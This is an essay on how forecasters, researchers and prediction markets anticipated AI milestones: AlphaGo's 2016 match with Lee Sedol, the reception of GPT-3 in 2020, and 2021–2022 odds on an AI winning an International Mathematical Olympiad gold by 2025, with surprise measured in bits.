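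Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, was an exception. At first she thought DeepMind must have no idea how strong the top players were. After learning more about the program, she told *Nature* that she was the one who had had no idea, and she gave each side a 50% chance. She knew Lee Sedol's strength personally and had information about AlphaGo that most professionals lacked. Her estimate was the closest to the platforms' among the Go players who gave a number.

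DeepMind's staff were careful in public. Forum members understood Hassabis to mean that the odds were about even. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, told *Nature* that he had not bet money on the match but that the team would be "very disappointed" to lose. He seems to have expected to win, though he was also promoting the event. One forum member thought less of the team's judgment because Silver had mispronounced Lee's name.

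Few people had real money at stake. On BitBet, a site for bets in bitcoin, the odds were about even on the eve of the match, and someone had staked 10 bitcoins, then worth about $4,000, on AlphaGo. One Go player pointed out that these odds were a bargain for anyone who expected Lee to win easily, but another distrusted the site, which seemed to have suspended payouts. CutFirstThinkLater suspected that most of the bettors knew nothing about Go and were trusting Google's name. Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, offered other members a £10 bet at evens that Lee would win. He must have put Lee's chances above 50%, but £10 is too little to show how sure he was.

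| Forecaster | When | Chance of AlphaGo winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | 8 March | 64% |
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 8 March | 65% |
| BitBet odds | 8 March | About 50% |
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | 50% |
| Hassabis, as forum members understood him | Before the match | About 50% |
| Superforecaster | February | 8% |
| Jean-Pierre, superforecaster | February | 5% |
| Lee Sedol, from a reported 80% per game | Before the match | About 6% |

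The crowds of hobby forecasters did better than the two superforecasters and nearly all the Go professionals. A single match can't prove they were better judges, but they were right to give more weight to what DeepMind might know than to the quality of the October games, which the professionals could see.

### Once AlphaGo led

AlphaGo won the first two games, on 9 and 10 March, and opinion shifted sharply in its favour. On the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining*, 73 forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one. If they treated the games as independent, that meant about 9% for each. One person who followed the match put the odds for the fourth game at 20 to 1 in AlphaGo's favour.

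Lee lost the third game and won the fourth on 13 March. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) attributes the win to his move 78, which the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, called "really brilliant", and to AlphaGo's mistake on the next move. By the platforms' figures, Lee's win was the most surprising event in Seoul, at 2 bits. It was about as surprising as the January news and more than three times as surprising as AlphaGo's victory in the match.

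### What the archived pages show today

Metaculus now displays 90% for a program beating a professional in 2016, because the question stayed open for almost five weeks after the Fan Hui news. That figure is easy to mistake for the odds on AlphaGo's match with Lee, because the question resolved on 15 March, the day of their last game.

Good Judgment Open's final crowd forecast gave AlphaGo a 98% chance of beating Lee. The question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game. The forecast reflects AlphaGo's lead, as it needed only one win from the remaining three games by then.

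| Question | Displayed now | Before the decisive news |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats a professional in 2016 (Metaculus) | 90%, or 0.15 bits | 27–30%, or 1.7–1.9 bits |
| AlphaGo beats Lee (Good Judgment Open) | 98%, or 0.03 bits | 65%, or 0.6 bits |
| Lee wins one of the last three games (Metaculus) | 25%, or 2 bits | Probably about the same |

The 25% figure does not seem to have this problem. The crowd's baseline score on that question is −109, which implies an average forecast of about 23% while it was open. If forecasters had been able to update after the match, both the average and the final figure would probably be much higher.

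The Go forum's poll changed in the same way because it never closed. Uberdude counted 17 votes for AlphaGo when it won the first game, and the page now shows 23, so at least six people voted for the program once it was ahead. On 15 March he congratulated the seven members who had predicted the exact score of 4–1, which now has 12 votes.

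## What did researchers expect of GPT-3, and how did they receive it?

GPT-3 was introduced in a paper that reported many test scores, with no match to win or lose, so the relevant expectations recorded before its release were about language models in general. They concerned whether these models would keep improving as they grew, and which tasks they would remain unable to do.

### What OpenAI built and reported

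*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3 as a scaled-up version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. Both are transformers, a type of neural network, and learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and by early 2020 the largest model of the same general kind had 17 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 10 times as many as that model and 117 times as many as GPT-2.

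Researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a task, which means they trained it further on thousands of solved examples of that task. For the few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues instead put typically 10 to 100 solved examples in GPT-3's prompt. They also tested it with a single example, and with only an instruction in plain English. The table gives GPT-3's percentage of correct answers on four tasks.

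| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, answered from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from the old SAT exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Restoring a word with random symbols inserted | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with all but its first and last letters scrambled | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |

GPT-3 scored 71.2% on trivia, matching or beating every earlier system that answered from memory, including those fine-tuned for the task. College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. Examples helped a great deal with the word puzzles but only a little with trivia, where the model must already have learned the answer in training.

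GPT-3 could also add numbers. Given 50 examples, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit problems right. In another test, Brown and colleagues gave about 80 Americans a set of short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and asked them which were which. The readers were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With articles from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time.

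GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences, for instance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in both. It beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 model about 500 times smaller, on only four of the eight language-understanding tests in SuperGLUE.

### What researchers had said before May 2020

OpenAI published its own forecast in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a range of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. Given enough training data, it followed

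L(*N*) = (*N*c/*N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of parameters and *N*c is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of the error. For a model with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, the formula gives a loss about 30% lower.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the formula does not predict performance on particular tasks. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful language tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it. A reader of their paper in January could expect a 175-billion-parameter model to predict text better than GPT-2, but had no particular reason to expect it to add two-digit numbers.

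They also warned that the trend could not continue forever. Their formulas contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the trend to break down at or before that point. GPT-3 has about a sixth of a trillion parameters, so the curve could have flattened before reaching GPT-3's size without contradicting the January paper.

All ten people who wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper four months later, so they probably knew more about OpenAI's plans than their readers did. In the GPT-3 paper's introduction, Brown and colleagues go further, calling it "plausible" that the ability to pick up a task from the prompt would improve strongly with scale, as the loss had. But they wrote the introduction after they had the results, so this claim explains why they ran the experiment and can't count as a prediction.

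Linguists and psychologists who doubted the approach had been more specific. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper, written while GPT-2 was still OpenAI's latest model, that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In an appendix, they prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". They concluded from its answers that the problem was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

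GPT-3 is such a model, and it added two-digit numbers without error when shown solved examples. Bender and Koller had given GPT-2 no solved examples, so the closest comparison is GPT-3's score with only an instruction. Brown and colleagues report that this score was well above that of the 13-billion-parameter version, which got about half the sums right with examples. The prompts differ, since OpenAI used digits in questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", but OpenAI's sums were harder. If the sentence in the appendix is read as a claim about which sums a text predictor can get right, GPT-3 had disproved it by the end of May. Bender and Koller's wider argument about meaning doesn't depend on that claim, because a program can produce correct sums without understanding them.

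Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of neural networks, had also faulted GPT-2, partly over the ability to use a new word after hearing it once, which developmental linguists study in children. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on this with invented words. They told it that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, and it wrote a sentence in which a little sister gets excited and starts doing "crazy farduddles".

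The sceptics had good reason to be unimpressed by what models could do from a prompt alone. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 had scored 4% on one set of factual questions and 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The best fine-tuned systems of 2020 scored more than 35 points higher on CoQA. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on it with only an instruction and 85 with examples. None of the earlier statements included a probability, so the surprise at GPT-3 can't be measured in bits, as it can for AlphaGo.

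### May 2020: the paper appears

GPT-3 got a quiet reception at first. The writer Gwern, in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, complained that OpenAI had released it "to remarkably little interest from researchers", with no blog post and no publicity campaign. The little public discussion he saw was dismissive. He has added to the essay since, but this passage refers to another OpenAI project as having come out "just weeks ago", so he seems to have written it soon after the GPT-3 paper.

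One of the dismissive responses was a detailed post by nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2. He fine-tuned it on collections of text he prepared himself, and ran a program based on it that wrote more than 15 blog posts a day. He wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in the last days of May and posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI.

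He called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". He thought GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed the power of much larger transformers before people knew about it. By 2020 everyone knew, and several laboratories had already built models larger than GPT-2. He also thought that OpenAI was too interested in standard benchmarks. GPT-2 had impressed him by being good at many things that nobody had designed it for, so a few more points on a reading test mattered little to him, and GPT-3 did not even do especially well on SuperGLUE. He did find the experiment with invented words remarkable, since earlier programs had struggled with such tasks. He could not understand why OpenAI had tried it only six times, and reported six successes, while running careful measurements on about 40 other tasks.

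Gwern saw the same facts as both good news for the approach and a reason for alarm. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he called GPT-3 an "obsolete architecture" that OpenAI had trained in the simplest way possible, and argued that better designs would therefore do much more. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters, and had thought that six earlier large models showed the scaling curves starting to bend, so that it might be hard to justify going beyond that size. GPT-3 was nearly twice as large, and its scores were still following the trend.

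This is better evidence of surprise than most recollections, because Gwern wrote it down within weeks and it was embarrassing for an enthusiast to admit. A prediction that scaling would keep working would have suited his essay better. He had doubted the trend despite knowing about the scaling-law papers. One person's expectation is weak evidence about the field, but he had followed the subject closely and still underestimated GPT-3. He was too cautious again when he wrote that the results were unlikely to set off an "arms race" among organisations building such models.

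On LessWrong, where many readers already took the scaling of neural networks seriously, nostalgebraist's post got more downvotes than his earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that a larger version of the same design would have more impressive and more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. The two agreed about what had happened but disagreed about how much the confirmed prediction mattered.

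After reading the GPT-3 paper, one commenter said his confidence that researchers could go on scaling up language models had risen from perhaps 60% to 90%. He had heard of the earlier large models and could see the trend, but "deep down" he had thought some unknown limit would stop it. If he had given scaling a 60% chance of working at this size, GPT-3 carried about 0.7 bits of surprise for him, roughly as much as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had for the crowds on the forecasting platforms. However, he gave the 60% figure in hindsight and may have misremembered it.

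Another commenter's estimate moved further, from below 30% to above 60%, on the chance that existing techniques could lead to superintelligence. He had tried many ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, and none had worked, so the sums in the GPT-3 paper contradicted his experience. Nostalgebraist, who had made GPT-2 write thousands of blog posts and was already used to its fluency, drew the opposite conclusion.

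One reader who came to the paper from Gwern's "glowing review" had fully expected GPT-3 to beat the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE using only examples in the prompt, and was surprised that it didn't.

In an early accusation of hindsight bias, a commenter in the same discussion called dxu asked nostalgebraist what he would have predicted, before reading the paper, for a model with 175 billion parameters. If he had no clear prediction, dxu wrote, his review could only be hindsight. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected better text prediction, similar gains on other tasks, and fine-tuned models still well ahead on most of them. This is roughly what OpenAI found, and he could have worked it out from published results. But he gave the answer after he knew the scores, and the discussion contains no earlier version of it.

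Dxu's question was fair, and it applied to the enthusiasts too. When nostalgebraist reviewed his own post much later, he still stood by most of its criticisms but withdrew the idea that everyone had known. He wrote that he had acted more confident than was justified that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, and had taken this for an established consensus, "which it (clearly!) wasn't".

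### Was few-shot learning new?

Much of the argument was about the claim in the title of OpenAI's paper that language models are "few-shot learners". Brown and colleagues credited the GPT-2 researchers with the method of using a prompt to tell a model which task to do, but said its results had been far inferior to those of fine-tuning. They claimed that the method worked much better in a larger model, and that the benefit of adding examples to the prompt often grew with the model's size.

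It is harder to tell whether the model learns a new skill from those examples or uses them to recognise a task it had already met in training. Brown and colleagues said that they did not know, and that the answer probably differed between tasks. Translation must come from training, but unscrambling words seemed to them the most likely case of learning from the prompt, because the puzzles are artificial and GPT-3 could rarely do them from an instruction alone.

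nostalgebraist's strongest criticism was of the arithmetic results. He argued that if GPT-3 had learnt ordinary addition from its training text, it should not need 50 solved sums to recognise the task, since the fiftieth would add almost nothing to the first 49. If it was instead working out the rules from the examples, it could reason about arbitrary formal systems, which would be astonishing in a language model, and he doubted it. To distinguish the two explanations, he proposed giving GPT-3 an invented arithmetic, in which the symbols have unfamiliar meanings, and seeing whether it did about as well as with the real one.

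Brown and colleagues had checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggested to them that the model was trying to do the calculation. The carrying errors are weak evidence for this, because a program that had memorised only the sums of single digits and applied them one column at a time would make the same mistake.

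The two sides also read the same graphs differently. One graph shows GPT-3's SuperGLUE score as the number of examples in the prompt rises from 0 to 32. Brown and colleagues describe a steady improvement, while nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example and after that "a pretty flat line". Dxu pointed to about eight tasks on which the smaller models scored close to chance and the full model did suddenly better, and suggested that larger models might show similar jumps on other tasks. The reply was that most of the observed jumps were indistinguishable from noise.

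dxu was right about arithmetic. OpenAI tested every model on 2,000 problems of each kind, so chance moves a score by only about one percentage point, and the full model got about twice as many two-digit problems right as the next largest. The objection was reasonable for some of the other tasks, because the curves jumped up and down from one model size to the next. Neither of them could tell from those graphs what a still larger model would do.

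A year later the same blogger, under the shorter name nost (2021), made a more careful case in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He argued that a larger model that does better with examples in the prompt may only have become better at guessing which task the person means, though people conclude that it has become better at the task. He cited experiments by another writer, janus, in which extra examples stopped helping once the instruction was clear enough. He also pointed out that GPT-3 with examples did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large. He thought this meant that either prompts showed only a small part of what GPT-3 could do or scaling had added surprisingly little.

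The word puzzles are the hardest results for this account to explain. GPT-3 restored 8% of the words in the symbol-removal task when it had only a plain English description, and 67% when it had examples. If the examples only clarified the task, the description must have been very poor, which is possible because OpenAI put little effort into wording its prompts. However the examples worked, a user could now get a useful result from a large model by typing a few lines, which nostalgebraist had thought in May would matter little in practice.

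### After people could use it

Nostalgebraist had expected that anyone with a real job for a language model would go on fine-tuning. In his experience, spending a few days preparing examples for the exact problem gave better results than any method that skipped this step. He had understood the paper well enough to argue about its graphs, but he took OpenAI's prompting experiments for a way of studying the model and did not imagine that anyone would sell it on that basis. In June, OpenAI opened a service to outside developers that worked through prompts, and he later wrote that its release "blindsided" him.

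Gwern's account in *The Scaling Hypothesis* agrees with this. He wrote that GPT-3 "finally drew some public notice" after OpenAI allowed limited access and people could experiment with it themselves. He thought the benchmarks had hidden its most striking abilities, since nothing in the standard scores would lead a reader to expect the jokes, poems or mostly working programming tutorials it could write. He advised people to read samples of its output instead of looking at the graphs. He chose the best examples to make his case, so his samples can't replace measurement, but they help explain why the same model could look routine in May and startling in July.

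Outside users also found that some of the scores published in May understated GPT-3's ability. GPT-3 had done badly on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but one user, Matt Brockman, closed about half of the gap to fine-tuned models just by rewriting the prompt.

Access was uneven, which affected whose opinions changed and when. Marcus, GPT-3's best-known critic that summer, wanted to test it himself, as he had tested GPT-2, but OpenAI refused to give access to him and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 157 tests that a researcher named Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020. The people showing the public what GPT-3 could do that summer were mostly people whom OpenAI had let in, so impressions from those months are likely to lean favourable.

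By early 2021 people commonly described GPT-3 as surprising. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about such models, says participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came "merely from scaling model and training data size". Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. In March *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, said the increase in scale "leads to surprising behavior", because GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been trained for.

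The survey also states that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July 2020, but the paper had been public since 28 May. Less than a year later, the survey's editors remembered GPT-3 as having arrived in July, probably because demonstrations of it were spreading then.

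## What odds did forecasters give in 2021 and 2022 to an olympiad gold by 2025?

In 2021 and 2022, several people estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their figures ranged from about 2% to 40%, partly because they had different events in mind. They could make these estimates years in advance because the contest publishes a score threshold every year, which makes a gold medal a much clearer event than "GPT-3 surprises people".

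### The challenge, and what programs could do

Leonardo de Moura, the computer scientist who created Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge on 7 September 2019. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. When someone on the project's forum asked about a prize, de Moura offered "glory, awards, AI legend status" and seven-digit salaries (de Moura, 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*).

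The project's web page, *IMO Grand Challenge*, sets out the proposed rules. The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a Lean proof that the kernel can check within ten minutes. It has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as human contestants do, but may use any amount of computing power. It may not consult the internet, and its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest. A student may earn some of a problem's seven points for a partial solution, but the AI earns either seven or none.

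At first, Lean's library of mathematics lacked some of the concepts needed to state every olympiad question. In September 2020 de Moura told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered that year's contest "we'd probably get a zero". The following July, Myers (2021) mentioned in *IMO 2021*, on the challenge's chat channel, that someone elsewhere seemed to think AI was ready for full olympiad problems. Daniel Selsam, a member of the team, replied "Not this year :)" and said they were still mostly working on Lean itself.

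In early February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that proved theorems in Lean. It had solved many problems from the AMC 12 and the AIME, two American school competitions that are easier than the olympiad, and two problems from past olympiads. A gold medal requires complete solutions to four or five of six new problems in nine hours.

Some olympiad problems were easier for machines than this record suggests. Geometry is one of the contest's four subjects, and software can often solve a geometry problem by turning it into equations. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who competed at the 2008 olympiad, guessed that ordinary automation would solve 5–10% of problems without any deep learning. He could imagine programs solving 20–40% with modest progress in deep learning and a fairly serious effort.

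### How Christiano and Yudkowsky reached their numbers

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing for years about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with rapid economic growth before AI became extremely powerful, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. On 22 November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, posted a transcript of the two discussing Christiano's essay on the subject (MIRI, 2021). In the comments they looked for an event in the next few years on which their odds clearly differed.

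Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky named several things that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. None of these would settle their disagreement soon, but the question of an olympiad gold by 2025 had a fixed deadline.

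Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving had a lot of untapped potential. He thought the field might be waiting for a new idea comparable to AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and tree search, and that someone might already have published it. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and the fall of the Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of it falling in 2024 at about 1%, raised that to perhaps 2% after more thought, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He said he had a feel for what would surprise him, and that few things did. He said this explained both his low estimate and why he found things like AlphaGo and GPT-3 "not that surprising".

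Another commenter then reported that the Metaculus crowd gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then. My probability is at least 16%". He is now known for this figure, but he got it by doubling the crowd's, and he said that he would have to look into the subject before going higher. When a participant suggested that they bet on something he thought more likely than not, he answered that he could rarely find such a thing, because the future "isn't that easy to predict".

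He also questioned whether Christiano could rule out anything four years ahead. He argued that sceptics keep saying something won't happen for ten years until about two years before it does. As evidence, he recalled asking a group of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. They were silent until one of them named Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. By his account, programs solved those the year after the two years were up. This is his recollection of an event years earlier, so it is weaker evidence than his forecast.

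Christiano replied that how far ahead he could see depended on how long and steady the trend was. Theorem proving had received little investment, so he thought somebody could spend a thousand times more and find many easy improvements. That made it hard to be confident even four years ahead, but he still gave a probability of less than 4%.

### Why a gold might come cheaply

Christiano changed his mind when he looked up past contests and found that he had greatly underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. He had remembered that it usually took five. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, and the gold threshold was 28 or lower in three of the ten contests from 2015 to 2024 (2015, 2017 and 2021).

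The difference matters a lot for a program that can solve only some kinds of problem. Problems 3 and 6 are usually much harder than the other four. In a year when four solutions are enough for gold, a program can skip both. In other years it has to solve at least one of them, because partial marks can't make up for the missing solution.

He imagined a very impressive theorem prover attempting each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020. He thought gold was unlikely in four of them (2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020) and "tough but possible" in another four. He could imagine the machine winning gold in the other two, 2011 and 2015. If two contests in ten are that favourable, the chance of at least one among the four from 2022 to 2025 is 59%. So he mainly doubted whether anyone would build a good enough program in time. He thought a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI would probably earn an honourable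 mention, with a reasonable chance of bronze, and that the publicity might persuade a laboratory to try harder.

Within days Christiano raised his estimate for gold to 8%. No program had improved in the meantime, so the change came from what he had learnt about the contest, though he admitted that other people's higher estimates had also influenced him. He said he deserved "to lose some points regardless" for his first estimate.

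He gave a 4% chance that an AI built before one of the four contests would solve that contest's hardest problem, a harder test that he thought was closer to the real disagreement. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He believed machines would take longest to solve hard problems that each need a new idea, which are often combinatorial.

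Christiano (2022) published these forecasts together in February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, prompted by OpenAI's theorem prover. Several readers who knew the olympiad thought he had misjudged the relation between the two numbers, but they disagreed about the direction. One would have bet that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, since the organisers choose problems that are hard for humans. Problem 3 of 2005, for instance, is an inequality with a one-line proof if the right algebra software is available. Christiano accepted part of this. He put the chance of such an inequality turning up in the hardest slot at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests, and gave a serious program an even chance of solving it. Those estimates alone imply a 5% chance of solving the hardest problem, more than the 4% he had forecast.

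Another reader, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a comparable contest, argued that gold was a much easier target. The jury accepts problems that can be solved by calculation if the work would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a computer can do it quickly. In 2015 the five easiest problems were two geometry problems that a program could solve by brute calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and an equation for an unknown function. A specialised program might solve all five, for 35 points, and be unable even to start on the sixth. The former medallist also gave better than even odds that AI could solve the easier combinatorics problems by 2024.

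Christiano agreed that the hardest problem was considerably harder than gold, though he thought the gap was smaller. The former medallist's argument is more convincing for the contest as a whole, because a program needs to be good at only some kinds of problem to win gold in a year like 2015. But the first reader was right that Christiano's definition of "hardest" is flawed, because it follows a fixed rule and can't exclude a problem that happens to suit machines.

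Three years later, on the page of a prediction market about the bet, Christiano wrote that he had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover winning gold in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard combinatorics problems. This mostly matches his comments from 2021 and 2022, in which he described the worry about easy years in detail and called the hardest problems very hard "for machines", but did not single out language models.

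### What the bet was worth

Neither man bet money, and Christiano proposed to settle the matter in "epistemic credit", the difference in bits between how surprised each man was by the outcome.

If an AI won gold, Christiano's 8% would mean 3.64 bits of surprise and Yudkowsky's 16% would mean 2.64, so Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, and Christiano would gain

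log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit

By this rule, an observer who trusted the two equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. A gold would shift the observer's trust far more than its absence would, because both men had expected no gold.

Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits from the bet by his own estimate of 16%, and Christiano only 0.04 bits by his estimate of 8%. Christiano had pointed out in November that only a series of such disagreements would show who was the better forecaster. If he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12% on eight events and none of them happened, the results would favor him by a factor of two.

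A reader objected that even doubling was too large a change, because neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question. The reader would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 if an AI won gold and Christiano's by 1.005 if none did. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling rule into a footnote. He had already written that the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it was a weak test of trend extrapolation because there was almost no trend.

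He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (an abrupt jump to very powerful systems) from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze would change neither, and he put the chance of one at perhaps 20%.

Christiano also asked Yudkowsky to name a figure higher than 16% if he believed one. Saying "at least 16%" would let a forecaster claim extra credit after a gold without losing more if there was none. Yudkowsky did not revise his forecast, and after emailing him, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

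### Other odds in early 2022

Some readers thought both men's forecasts were too low. One, who would have taken Yudkowsky's side, believed that most people working in deep learning would "go even higher than 16%", excluding those with inside knowledge of theorem-proving projects. Christiano guessed that opinion was more divided outside that group, and that most academics in AI would agree with him. He was uneasy that his own view might be the unusual one, because he had hoped to bet against someone whose forecast was far from everyone else's. Neither had a survey, so their exchange shows only that informed people disagreed about what the field expected.

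One reader opened a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money. It would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A trader soon reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%, saying the bet seemed "a steal on the merits" except that it would tie up the money for years.

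The trader's complaint may explain why the price stopped so far above Christiano's 8%. At 40%, a contract that pays one unit if no AI wins gold costs 0.60. Someone who agreed with Christiano would value it at 0.92, an expected gain of 53%, or about 12% a year over almost four years. That may not be worth the wait when other bets pay off within weeks. The market's creator recognised the problem and suggested lending traders small sums to make up for it.

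The 40% is therefore weak evidence of what anybody believed. It came from a new play-money market with few traders, and one person had just moved the odds by 18 points. It was closer to what happened than any of that year's carefully considered forecasts, but an outsider in February 2022 would have had little reason to trust it more.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, collected many more forecasts under stricter conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the risk of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and one of its 172 questions was about the olympiad.

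According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and debate over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts. To encourage participants to share what they knew, they also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For the many questions that would not have an answer for decades, the organisers also looked at how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022.

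The olympiad question asked for the year in which an AI would win gold. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters had given the 2025 result a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups' median forecasts for the year of a gold were therefore later than 2025. The probabilities correspond to 5.4 and 3.5 bits of surprise, compared with 0.6 bits for the forecasting platforms when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

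The institute published the probabilities only after the event, but the participants had finalized their forecasts almost three years earlier, so hindsight can't have changed them. The forecasts are also better evidence than the comments under Christiano's post because they come from a known group of people who had a reason to be accurate.

The domain experts ended up close to Christiano and to the Metaculus crowd of November 2021. After almost four months of arguing with experts, the superforecasters still gave less than a third of Christiano's figure. Some of their pessimism may have been justified, because the July 2022 contest had passed without an AI gold by the time forecasts closed, leaving three contests instead of four. If each contest had been equally likely to produce a gold, this would have reduced Christiano's 8% to about 6%, still well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

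Some public evidence pointed the other way. In June 2022, as the tournament began, an article shared on the Manifold page reported that AI systems had improved on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, much faster over the past year than forecasters had predicted. MATH mostly tests whether the final answer is right, while an olympiad requires a full proof, so a superforecaster could reasonably have given the news limited weight.

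### Forecasts of different events

The forecasts look easy to compare because they all mention an olympiad gold, but they differ in what would count as one.

| Forecaster | When | What had to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | November 2021 | An open-source AI wins gold by 2025 | About 8% (median 2039) |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | The technical ability exists by the end of 2025 | 16% |
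| Christiano | November 2021, restated February 2022 | An AI built before a 2022–2025 contest wins gold there | 8% |
| Christiano | Same | Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% |
| Manifold, after one large trade | Early 2022 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | 40% |
| XPT domain experts | By October 2022 | An AI wins gold, 2025 result | 8.6% |
| XPT superforecasters | By October 2022 | An AI wins gold, 2025 result | 2.3% |

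The Metaculus figure is the hardest to interpret because *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened on 8 March 2021, covers only programs that anyone can obtain, as the Grand Challenge requires. A participant in the November discussion argued that this put Metaculus closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano. Companies probably wouldn't release a winning system, so forecasters who gave 8% to an open-source gold should give a good deal more to any gold. If half of the possible golds would qualify, 8% for an open-source gold implies 16% for any gold. Another participant guessed that most forecasters hadn't noticed the condition and would have moved their dates later if someone had pointed it out. In that case, their 8% was in effect a forecast of any gold, the same as Christiano's.

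Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and dropped it from his forecast. The condition he used instead was vague. The ability had to exist by the end of 2025, as shown for instance on past olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on. A laboratory could therefore succeed months after the last contest, on an easier set of problems. Christiano later wrote that he would have given about 10% to an AI solving the 2025 paper by the end of that year, and a much higher probability if it could attempt any past contest at any time. Part of the gap between 8% and 16% may therefore come from the two men forecasting slightly different things.

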